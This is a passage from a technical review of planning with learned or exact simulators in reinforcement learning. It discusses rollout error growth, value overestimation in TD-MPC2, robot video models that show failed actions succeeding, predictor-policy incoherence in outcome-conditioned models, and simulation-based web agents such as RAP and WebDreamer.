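All this takes a lot of computation. The version that won 100–0 trained on 4.9 million games and used 1,600 simulations per move, which is more than a trillion simulations if games average at least 200 moves. Shah and colleagues prove that repeated search and learning can bring the error below any chosen level, using a simple learner that averages nearby examples. The number of samples needed grows roughly as ε^−(4+d), where ε is the error and d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the error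 takes about 64 times as many samples for d = 2 and about 16,000 times as many for d = 10. Neural networks can do much better when a problem has structure they can exploit, but this proof doesn't cover them.

The way a program learns from its searches also matters. Suppose it searches h steps deep to choose actions, follows them for m steps, and then trains its value function on the rewards plus its old estimate of the state it reached. Efroni and colleagues show that one such round can multiply the largest error by as much as

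γ^m + γ^h

With γ = 0.95, m = 1 and h = 5, this is 1.72, so a round of training can make the values worse. Training instead on the improved values that the search has already computed just below the root avoids this. Each round then multiplies the error by at most γ^h, which is 0.77 here, with almost no extra computation. Training on the final results of whole games, as AlphaGo Zero did, also avoids the problem, because the training target contains no old estimate.

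### Nested rollouts

A planner can also improve its default policy without training by running a small search for every move inside a rollout. In the three-cards game, one level of this nesting is enough, because a planner with random rollouts already plays the later cards correctly. In a single-agent problem with enough samples, adding a level of nesting never makes the planner play worse.

Using search to choose moves inside rollouts increases the computation very quickly. Suppose there are 10 actions per state, 50 moves to the end and 100 rollouts per action. An ordinary decision takes about 50,000 simulated moves. Choosing every move inside those rollouts with another 100 rollouts per action raises the total to about 1.25 billion. Soemers and colleagues note that search inside rollouts can make a program stronger even though it leaves time for fewer rollouts, so a very small inner search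 may be worth the extra computation.

In 1996, according to Bertsekas, TD-Gammon looked a few moves ahead, played a short rollout from there, and then evaluated the resulting position with its neural network. A short rollout takes less time than a full one and leaves fewer moves to the default policy, but any error in the network's evaluation carries into the value estimate.

### What recent planners use

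Learned values are now common at the leaves of the search tree. The version of AlphaZero that Oren and colleagues tested in 2026 uses them, and Bertsekas lists the chess programs Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish among those that have successfully adopted a similar design. Random rollouts need only a simulator, so they remain an option where nobody has trained a value function.

*TD-M(PC)²* applies the same idea to continuous control. Its planner optimises a short sequence of actions in a learned simulator and adds a learned value for the final state. The method also keeps the learned policy close to the planner's behaviour, because the learned values can be very inaccurate when the two act differently.

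## What changes when the simulator itself is learned?

The rules of Go or backgammon provide an exact simulator. Nobody has such rules for a humanoid robot in a kitchen, so the agent must learn a simulator from recorded experience. That experience comes from a behaviour policy, which may be a human operator, an earlier version of the agent or the agent's own planner, and it includes few actions that this policy doesn't take. A planner is useful mainly because it can test other actions, but the simulator has the least data about those.

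Suppose that all the data in the three-cards game come from a player who always plays three diamonds and collects 1. A simulator that predicts a reward of 1 for any cards fits these data perfectly. Random rollouts in this simulator give a first diamond a value of 1, although random play after it really earns 1/4. The simulator error is +3/4 and the policy gap, measured against the optimal value, is −3/4, so the two cancel. A first heart also gets a value of 1, but it is really worth 1/2, so its errors don't cancel. The planner therefore gives both cards the same value. A better default policy wouldn't help, because every policy earns 1 in this simulator, which is the value of the behaviour policy that produced the data.

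*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation x. Then for any predictor of success f(x,a), the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action and fits the data equally well, because a is always π(x) in the data and the two predictors therefore agree on every example. This shows only that the data allow a simulator that ignores the action. A trained network may still learn what an action does from similar situations in which the behaviour policy acted differently.

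### Why errors grow and planners find them

A rollout feeds each predicted state back into the simulator, so errors accumulate. Suppose that a single prediction is off by at most ε, and that the same action leaves two states at most L times as far apart as before. The error e_k after k steps then satisfies

e_{k+1} ≤ ε + L·e_k

because the simulator adds a new error and the environment stretches the old one. The rollout starts from the true state, so e_0 = 0, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) derives

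e_k ≤ ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

After 20 steps, the bound is 20ε if L = 1 and about 187ε if L = 1.2. If L = 0.8, it never exceeds 5ε. But the bound holds only if the one-step error stays below ε throughout the rollout. Unfamiliar actions can push the error above ε, and the simulator must then continue from states that are also unfamiliar.

Shorter rollouts reduce this problem but rely sooner on a learned value function, which can also be inaccurate in states it was not trained on. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that most methods limit rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps. It also describes cases in which short rollouts lead to large overestimates even with an exact simulator, because they end in states whose values the agent never learned directly. Its method uses longer rollouts so that discounting gives the final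 value estimate less weight.

A planner that takes the highest estimate tends to choose options that its simulator overrates, as the bridge program GIB did when it chose its bids. If 100 options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the highest estimate is too high by about 2.5s on average, or about 3.9s with 10,000 options. Unlike sampling noise, the simulator's errors don't shrink with more rollouts.

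Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what this does to plans, using published simulators that predict a compressed form of future camera images. The main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes and samples again around those. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan in the real environment. In a task that requires moving through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted outcome kept improving.

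They tested 13 combinations of simulator, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, so longer planning is often harmless. As a remedy, Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%. Some of the bad plans on that task had exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, so cleaner data would also have helped.

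No realistic simulator can rule out ranking errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers all policies, including those that change over time. It proves that if a simulator ranks them at all differently from the real environment, it puts at least one pair in the opposite order, except in trivial cases where all policies are worth the same. The theorem gives no estimate of how much such an error reduces the return or how likely a planner is to encounter one.

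### How far MuZero's simulator can be trusted

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, plans without being given the rules. It learns a simulator that predicts rewards, values and the choices of its own search, but not what the board or screen will look like. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so the researchers could compare the predicted rewards of any action sequence with the true ones.

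Predictions for the agent's own behaviour were very accurate over short horizons but got steadily worse up to the limit of 5 or 10 steps. He et al. then listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments, and sorted them by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the less likely a sequence was, the larger the error in its predicted value. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agents became more predictable.

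Many of these sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose, so errors on them might not matter. A more relevant test used the simulator from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less evident in Breakout, where the test looked only five steps ahead. If the simulator gets the value of a better policy wrong, searching deeper in that simulator won't reveal that the policy is better.

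To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the learned values at the leaves of the search with random rollouts in the simulator. They kept MuZero's selection rule, which takes the action with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c·P(a|s)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s) and N(s,a) are visit counts, and c grows slowly during the search. P(a|s) is the policy prior, the probability a policy network gives to the action. An action with a prior of 0.01 gets one fiftieth the exploration bonus of an equally visited action with a prior of 0.5. For comparison, He and colleagues also ran the search with the same prior for every action.

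Without the learned prior, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only moderately well in Cart Pole. With the prior, planning beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout, and the gains were small compared with those from planning in the exact simulator.

Random rollouts consist largely of action sequences that a trained agent would hardly ever choose, and the learned simulator is least accurate on those sequences. The experiment therefore combines a poor default policy with a simulator that is bad at predicting that policy's results. The runs in the exact simulator help separate the two problems because they used the same kind of rollouts. The advantage of the learned prior shrank quickly in the exact simulator as the number of simulations grew, but not in the learned one. MuZero doesn't show these failures in normal use. With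 its learned values, the full agent did much better than its policy network alone.

In AlphaZero, which has exact rules, the prior speeds up the search by directing it to promising moves. In MuZero, it also keeps the search among actions that the simulator predicts well. He et al. confirmed this in Cart Pole, where simulated paths had smaller value errors under the learned prior than under a uniform one. But the simulator predicts those actions well because the agent often takes them, so the prior also keeps plans close to what the agent already does. A long enough search can overcome a bad prior when the rules are exact, but in a learned simulator it may only converge on the simulator's error, which the agent needs real experience with the unfamiliar action to correct.

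### When the planner collects the data

Learned values can have the same problem even when the simulator is accurate. TD-MPC2 is a leading method for continuous control, such as making a simulated robot walk. At each step, its planner simulates 512 sequences of three actions and uses a learned value to estimate what follows each sequence. It refines the best sequences over six rounds, then carries out only the first action of the result. The agent also trains a network, called the nominal policy, that picks actions directly. This network serves as the default policy, because the learned value is meant to predict how well the network would do after the first three steps.

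The agent trains the value function towards the target

r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and π is the nominal policy. But the planner chose the actions in the data, so the agent may never have tried π(s′) in that state. If Q is too high there, no recorded outcome corrects it. The agent also trains π to choose actions with a high Q, which draws π towards these errors.

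*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the predicted values at the start of an episode with the nominal policy's actual returns, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Task | Numbers to choose per action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running task | 61 | 2159% |

In the running task, the predicted value was almost 23 times the real one. The policy gap pushes the estimate down instead, because the planner usually acts better than the nominal policy, as *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out.

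Lin and colleagues use a graph of six states, two of which end the episode, to explain how good planning in familiar situations can preserve the error, which then causes bad decisions elsewhere. The agent looks one step ahead, and its value estimates for the end states are wrong. When it starts on the left, it still finds the best action and collects a reward of 10, so it never visits the other end state and never corrects that state's value. When it starts on the right, the wrong value leads it to the worse end state. An agent that followed its value estimates without looking ahead would have visited the overrated state straight away and discovered the mistake.

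They also argue that the errors build up over training, but their proof only weakly supports this. It gives an upper bound on the gap between the planner and the nominal policy. With TD-MPC2's settings (γ = 0.99 and three steps), that bound allows the gap to grow about 66-fold in one round of training, so it can't show that the gap does grow.

To keep the nominal policy close to the planner, their method trains π to maximise the average of

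Q(s,a) − α·log π(a|s) + β·log μ(a|s)

where the actions a come from π, and μ(a|s) is the planner's probability of choosing a when it collected the data. The α term encourages variety, and the β term penalises actions that the planner was unlikely to take. This greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks. Average return more than doubled on a set of humanoid tasks but improved only slightly on seven other control tasks. A version that ignored Q and simply imitated the planner did almost as well on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from staying near the data.

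*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) later compared several methods on more than 50 tasks, with mixed results. One of the methods, MR.Q, learns a simulator but normally doesn't plan with it. The scales differ between the sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
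|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-MPC2 with the constraint | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MR.Q without a planner | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with a planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MR.Q with a planner and cautious values | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The constraint doubled TD-MPC2's score on humanoids with hands but lowered it on humanoids without them. Adding a planner to MR.Q made it much worse on the first two sets of tasks, even though its simulator was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Chang and colleagues found that the planner's data caused large overestimates here too. Their own method, in the last row, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate. It also includes a few smaller changes, but reducing the ten value functions to two lost much of the gain on Gym and on humanoids with hands.

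One suggested reason imitation works less well is that the planner's choices change quickly during training. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) raises a similar concern about recorded actions going out of date. It reruns the planner to get fresh actions for the policy to imitate, with an optional penalty on plans whose returns are uncertain. The penalty also favours familiar actions, though less directly.

The error can be an underestimate as well as an overestimate. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found that TD-MPC2's values on a task in which a simulated dog has to run were too high early in training and too low by the end. When they trained TD-MPC2 without its planner, its values were fairly accurate for its own weak policy. But when a much stronger policy controlled the dog, they were far too low and almost the same for every episode.

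The policy gap explains some of this underestimation, but the lack of variation suggests another cause. The agent had probably never reached the states that lead to high returns, so its value function couldn't distinguish between them. The version trained with the planner still underestimated the strong policy, but by much less. A planner can therefore provide useful experience as well as cause overestimates.

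### Robot simulators that predict success

Many robot simulators are video models. They take a camera image and either a series of actions or a written instruction, and generate a video of what should happen next. They are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) tested whether such models also show actions succeeding when they should fail.

They took recorded successes, kept the first image, and changed the actions in one of six ways: gripping too weakly, releasing the object too early, letting it slip while carrying it, making unsteady contact, tilting the wrist, or overshooting the object. For models that take written instructions, they described the mistake instead. Automated judges then checked whether the video still showed the robot succeeding. On held-out examples, these judges agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time.

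The 12 models generated a success for between 12.8% and 87.2% of the altered actions, and nine of them did so for more than half. In a smaller pilot study, Yang and colleagues warned that Wan2.1, which had the lowest rate in the main test, may have low rates because its videos are so poor that a success is hard to recognise.

More training on successes can make the problem worse. The table shows two sizes of DreamDojo, a robot video model, before and after further training on demonstrations from a humanoid robot.

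| DreamDojo version | Completes the task with normal actions | Shows success with altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 14% | 51.3% |
| 2 billion, further trained | 92% | 76.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | 18% | 87.2% |
| 14 billion, further trained | 92% | 87.2% |

Further training made both models much better at showing normal actions. It also made the smaller model more likely to show a mistake as a success, which the larger one already did most of the time. In a simulator like this, a careless default policy can get nearly the same predicted results as a careful one. As in the example with three diamonds, the planner's estimates then reflect the skill of the people who recorded the demonstrations.

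A weakness of the benchmark is that it counts the altered actions as failures by design. Xu and colleagues made similar alterations at several strengths and carried out each one. In one set of simulated tasks, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded, so some of the predicted successes that the benchmark counts as errors may be correct. But the bias also appeared when they used only the 484 confirmed failures, for which a published model predicted success 79% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model gave failed attempts an average value of 0.601 and the matching successes 0.603, so it barely distinguished between them.

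They then trained the model further on the altered sequences, both failures and successes, so it had examples of different actions from the same starting point. Across four training runs, it predicted success for 30% to 43% of the confirmed failures, compared with 80% after the same amount of training on the original data. With a real robot arm and a different video model, the number of failing attempts predicted to succeed fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

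A lower rate of failures predicted as successes doesn't alone prove that a simulator has improved, because a model that always predicts failure would have a rate of zero. On another set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but rated 99% of successes as failures. On the first set, the further training taught the model to separate failures from successes, but it also raised the share of successes rated as failures from 31% to 38%.

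The better predictions haven't yet led to better robot control. Across four sets of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded about 97% of the time with or without the new data. Using the model to choose the best of several candidate plans also brought no clear benefit.

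## Whose future actions does a predictive model expect when it acts?

A learned simulator predicts what follows an action. A model trained on complete records of behaviour, such as games with their results, also learns to predict the actions themselves, so it can be used to act. The Decision Transformer, for example, predicts a player's next action from the current state and the reward that the player went on to collect. To get good play, the user enters a high reward, and the program carries out the action the model predicts. The model then imitates the players in its data who did well.

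The program simulates nothing, but the value of a default policy still affects its choices. Suppose that all the players in the data follow the same policy π and that each game ends in success (R = 1) or failure. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor conditioned on success takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R = 1) = π(a|s) · Q^π(s,a) / V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s,a) is the share of players who succeeded after taking a in state s. A planner would get the same value from a very large number of rollouts with π as the default policy. The predictive model needs no rollouts because its training data already contain them.

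### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues use the three-cards game, where a first diamond pays only if two more follow, to show what this does to the model's choices. Conditioned on winning, a perfect predictor of random players, who win 1/4 of their games after a first diamond, 1/2 after a first heart and 3/8 overall, opens as follows:

P(diamond | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (3/8) = 1/3

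P(heart | win) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/8) = 2/3

After opening with a diamond, this model always plays two more, because no other continuation wins. It would therefore win every game by opening with a diamond, but it usually opens with a heart because the players in its data often failed after a diamond. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses each move as if a less competent player will take over afterward, so it tends to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row.

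A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the predictions about the training players are already correct. Skilled players in the data help if there are enough of them. Suppose a tenth of the players are experts who always play diamonds and the rest play at random. Many random players also open with a diamond, so only 18% of the players who do are experts. The conditioned model still opens with a heart in 51% of games, and it prefers the diamond only when experts make up more than a ninth of the players.

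To measure incoherence, let G(π) be the policy that results from conditioning π on success. The incoherence of π is

κ(π) = Σ_s D_KL( G(π)(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) )

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

Incoherence is zero when conditioning on success no longer changes the policy, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the mismatch does. For random play in the three-cards game, the incoherence κ is 1.44 (using natural logarithms and leaving out states from which no win is possible). About 96% of this comes from the second and third cards after a diamond, where conditioning makes the play perfect. The first card, where the model errs, contributes only 0.06.

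### Retraining on its own successes

The remedy that Douglas and colleagues study is to let the conditioned model play, train it on the games it wins, and repeat. They prove that this converges on an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state. In a game with a single move, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) · P(win | a)^k

so an action that wins twice as often as another doubles its relative probability in each round. In longer games, the last move improves first, because its value doesn't depend on any later choices. The move before it then leads to nearly perfect play and can improve in turn, and so on back to the first move.

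In the three-cards game, the successive policies are as follows.

| Rounds of conditioning | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |

The first round makes the opening worse, although the model wins more games because it plays the later cards correctly. After that, the odds of opening with a diamond double each round. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves convergence for a more general version, which weights each action by the reward that followed it, and includes environments with random transitions. Both proofs assume that the model fits its data exactly and has unlimited games to learn from.

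Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on tic-tac-toe with a small neural network trained on all 255,168 possible games. They conditioned it on winning, had it play against an opponent that moved at random, and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own games with their results. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. They measured incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's play with and without conditioning.

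| Conditioned model | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, first | Incoherence, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round, and the model improved even when it moved second, though it never moved second in the fine-tuning games. But incoherence fell and then rose again, and for the first player it ended higher than it began. The experiment therefore gives little reason to credit the better scores to lower incoherence, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. The model was also still far from perfect play, which wins almost every game against random moves when it goes first.

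### Mistaking its own actions for knowledge

An earlier problem with the same kind of model makes it too optimistic. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The data show what the expert chose and found, but not what the expert knew. When the model acts, it has to pick a box at random, yet it then predicts a prize with certainty. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion.

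The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which reveals nothing about facts that were settled before it:

P(prize | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

The delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. In another example, a slot machine has five arms, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own pull as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then pays nothing, the model multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. A failed pull therefore doubles the odds in the arm's favour. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls in which the model made this mistake, and in two of them it settled on a wrong arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions,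 it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

A language model may do something similar when it guesses the author of a research paper and then continues writing as if the guess were fact. The problem is small when the context already contains most of what the expert knew.

Douglas and colleagues also tested a remedy for this, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five varied. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock always opened by the time they had set the last switches. The model didn't know the last five digits, but it predicted that the lock would open when it set those switches itself. The researchers measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the predicted and true chances of the lock opening. Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts, labelled with the actual outcomes,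 reduced the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18.

The model learned to predict that its guesses would often be wrong, but its success rate at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The failed attempts were essential, because a model retrained only on locks that opened would keep predicting success. The expert data was also useful, since a model trained only on random attempts succeeded just 0.05% of the time.

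### When luck looks like skill

Conditioning on a good outcome also selects people who were lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the players in the data choose equally often among three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average overall. A third of the players who received exactly 1 had taken this gamble, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time and gets −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

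This error makes the model overvalue options that depend on chance, whereas incoherence makes it undervalue options that depend on its own later skill. In the three-cards game, both errors favour the heart. If the training players chose their first card at random but played perfectly afterwards, the conditioned model would open with a heart a third of the time, because half of the games that open with a heart are won by luck. The real training players play poorly after the first card, which raises this to two thirds.

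Paster and colleagues prove that a conditioned model can reliably reach an outcome only if knowing the outcome does not improve predictions of the environment's random events. Winning a gamble fails this test because it reveals how the chance event turned out. Their method, ESPER, groups records by the player's behavior so that a record's group does not reveal its luck, then conditions on each group's average return. ESPER scored 1.00 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on the puzzle 2048, where 1 is the maximum. Ordinary conditioning scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

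Repeated retraining can also remove the effect of luck if the target stays the same. The gamble yields a reward of 1 only half as often as the safe action, so the model's chance of gambling falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9. But if only a gamble can produce the target reward, every round selects for gambling, no matter how much it loses on average.

Mixing data from different goals can stop the process from converging. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two goals and two actions, where each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and otherwise leads to the other goal. The agent trains on all its attempts and labels each with the goal it happened to reach. Only 60% of the attempts that reached a goal used the right action for it, so the retrained agent picks the right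 action 60% of the time, and further rounds don't help. Even if the agent starts with the optimal policy, its success rate falls from 60% to 52%. According to *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), methods of this kind find optimal policies in deterministic environments and can get close to them when there is very little randomness.

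### Tests on large language models

Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which examined whether a model's record of past actions changes how well it acts. They had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, became less accurate. One explanation is that a model trained to continue text continues an error-prone record with more errors.

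Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their reinforcement learning training may have optimized them for correct answers rather than likely continuations. But the cause is uncertain, because their earlier reasoning also disappears from the context and they don't refer back to their previous answers.

A model that recognises its own writing could, in principle, predict its own next steps instead of those of an average author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that when models trained to act as assistants predict what comes next, the entropy (uncertainty) of their predictions is three to four times lower on their own text than on text from elsewhere. Models without this further training barely distinguished between their own text and that of other models. In one model family, the difference appeared after supervised training on example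 answers, before any reinforcement learning. These results concern recognition and certainty, and don't show whether a model expects its later steps to be competent.

Chaudhry (2026, *Is it RL or Data?*) tested retraining on a 4-billion-parameter model, using counting problems with checkable answers. The model's initial accuracy was 67.3%. One round of training on its own correct answers gave between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the set of problems, and three rounds on one set gave 70.1%. GRPO reached 77.8% on the same set. It generated new answers from the updated model 300 times and also learned from wrong ones, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered more. The original model could solve 98% of a sample of test problems at least once in 64 attempts, so GRPO mainly made success more reliable. The theorem describes a similar change, since retraining on successes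 only shifts probability between actions that the starting policy already takes. Chaudhry did not measure incoherence.

Training with hidden information, as in the two-box example, is now common for language models. In self-distillation, a model learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has seen the solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, warn that the model can come to rely on information it won't have when it is used. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the informed copy recovered from failed partial solutions 77% of the time, and the model itself 37%. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that training a model to express too little uncertainty can make its reasoning substantially worse, even when all the training examples are correct.

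Language models are too optimistic when researchers ask them directly how likely they are to succeed. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances before starting tasks in a computer terminal, and their average estimates were 13 to 41 percentage points too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that every model it tested on coding problems overestimated its chances. Incoherence would make a model too cautious, but a model's stated forecast may not match the expectations that shape its choice of action. Neither study tested those expectations directly by having a model choose between a demanding plan and a safe one, then measuring how well it does after each.

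## How well do language-model agents judge plans by simulating them?

An agent can also write out its simulation in words, which shows what it expects to happen. Before clicking a link, for example, a web agent can describe the page that would open, choose a next click on that page, and judge whether these clicks would bring it closer to the goal. The same language model often does all three.

### Three roles in one simulated plan

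In such a simulation, a default policy chooses the later actions, a simulator predicts their effects, and a scorer turns the result into a number. The rules of a board game determine the score, but most web pages have no score, so the scorer is usually a language model too. Its mistakes are another source of error.

Write F(π, M, S) for the average estimate with default policy π, simulator M and scorer S. The estimate should equal F(μ, E, R), where μ is the agent's real future policy, E is the real environment and R scores what actually happens. Swapping one role at a time splits the error into three parts:

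Scoring error: F(π, M, S) − F(π, M, R)

Simulator error: F(π, M, R) − F(π, E, R)

Policy gap: F(π, E, R) − F(μ, E, R)

Suppose a plan needs two correct steps. The real agent gets each step right with probability 0.9, but the default policy does so with probability 0.7. The simulator shows half of all wrong steps as correct. The scorer gives 1 to a success and 0.4 to a failure, because a failed attempt still looks like progress.

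| What the simulation uses | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All three faulty parts | 0.83 |
| A correct scorer, the rest unchanged | 0.72 |
| An exact simulator, the rest unchanged | 0.69 |
| The agent's real policy, the rest unchanged | 0.94 |
| All three correct | 0.81 |

The faulty estimate is almost right because a scoring error of +0.11 and a simulator error of +0.23 nearly cancel a policy gap of −0.32. Correcting only one of the three makes the estimate worse. Swapping the parts in a different order would divide the total error differently, since a default policy's mistakes matter less when the simulator doesn't show their effects. The same faults may not cancel for another plan, and the agent may then rank the two plans wrongly.

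### How RAP and WebDreamer make a decision

*Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) was an early attempt to separate choosing actions from predicting their effects. Its main example was RAP (Reasoning via Planning), which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. RAP puts one language model inside a Monte Carlo tree search.

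In one test, the agent had to rearrange blocks into given stacks. The program lists the legal moves, and the model predicts where the blocks will be after each one. A move's reward depends on how likely the model was to choose it and how many of the goal's conditions its predicted result meets. Beyond the search tree, the default policy takes the move with the highest immediate reward until the rollout reaches the goal or a depth limit. With LLaMA-33B, this search solved 64% of problems that needed two, four or six steps, while prompting the model to reason step by step solved almost none.

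*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, points out that RAP uses the same model to choose moves and to evaluate them. Errors can therefore reinforce each other. If the model favors a move too strongly, it is more likely to include that move in the rollout and also scores it too highly. Hao and colleagues found that the model's preference was typically reliable close to the goal but less so further away.

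WebDreamer gives the roles to separate modules. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an agent that can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. GPT-4o first proposes candidate actions and drops irrelevant ones. For each remaining candidate, it describes how the page would change, picks a next action on the predicted page and describes that action's effect. It then rates the outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages the ratings over several simulations. "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks it on the real site and repeats the process from the page that opens.

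In their experiments, however, simulating a single step worked best. The default policy then chooses no actions, so the scorer has to account for the steps that weren't simulated. A page is "on track" only if the agent can finish the task from there, so the rating depends on an unstated assumption about what the agent will do next. A page from which the agent nearly always finishes and one from which it rarely does can both get 0.5.

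Gu and colleagues also swapped the simulator while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The table shows the percentage completed in each of three sets of web tasks.

| Simulator | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent acts directly) | 20.2 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2 | 31.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18.3 | 31.0 | 21.0 |
| Dreamer-7B | 24.0 | 35.0 | 21.9 |
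| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 37.0 | 23.6 |

Dreamer-7B is the smaller Qwen model after training on 3.1 million examples of how web pages respond to actions. This training raised success by 4 to 5 points on every set, which suggests that simulator errors had been lowering the agent's success. The evidence is limited, though, because Mind2Web-Live and the Online-Mind2Web sample have only about 100 tasks each. A search that tried actions on the actual VisualWebArena sites, and reset the sites to backtrack, completed 26.2% of tasks. It took more than four times as long as WebDreamer with GPT-4o, and an agent can't reset most live websites.

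### Plans that fail in the real game

Web pages mostly change only when the agent acts, but in a market or a negotiation other people act too, and the simulator has to predict what they will do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. Their main test used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players try to capture supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect simultaneously. A rules engine can compute the true result of any set of orders.

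The agent was DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, and copies of it played the six opponents. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. In the real engine, it succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting positions.

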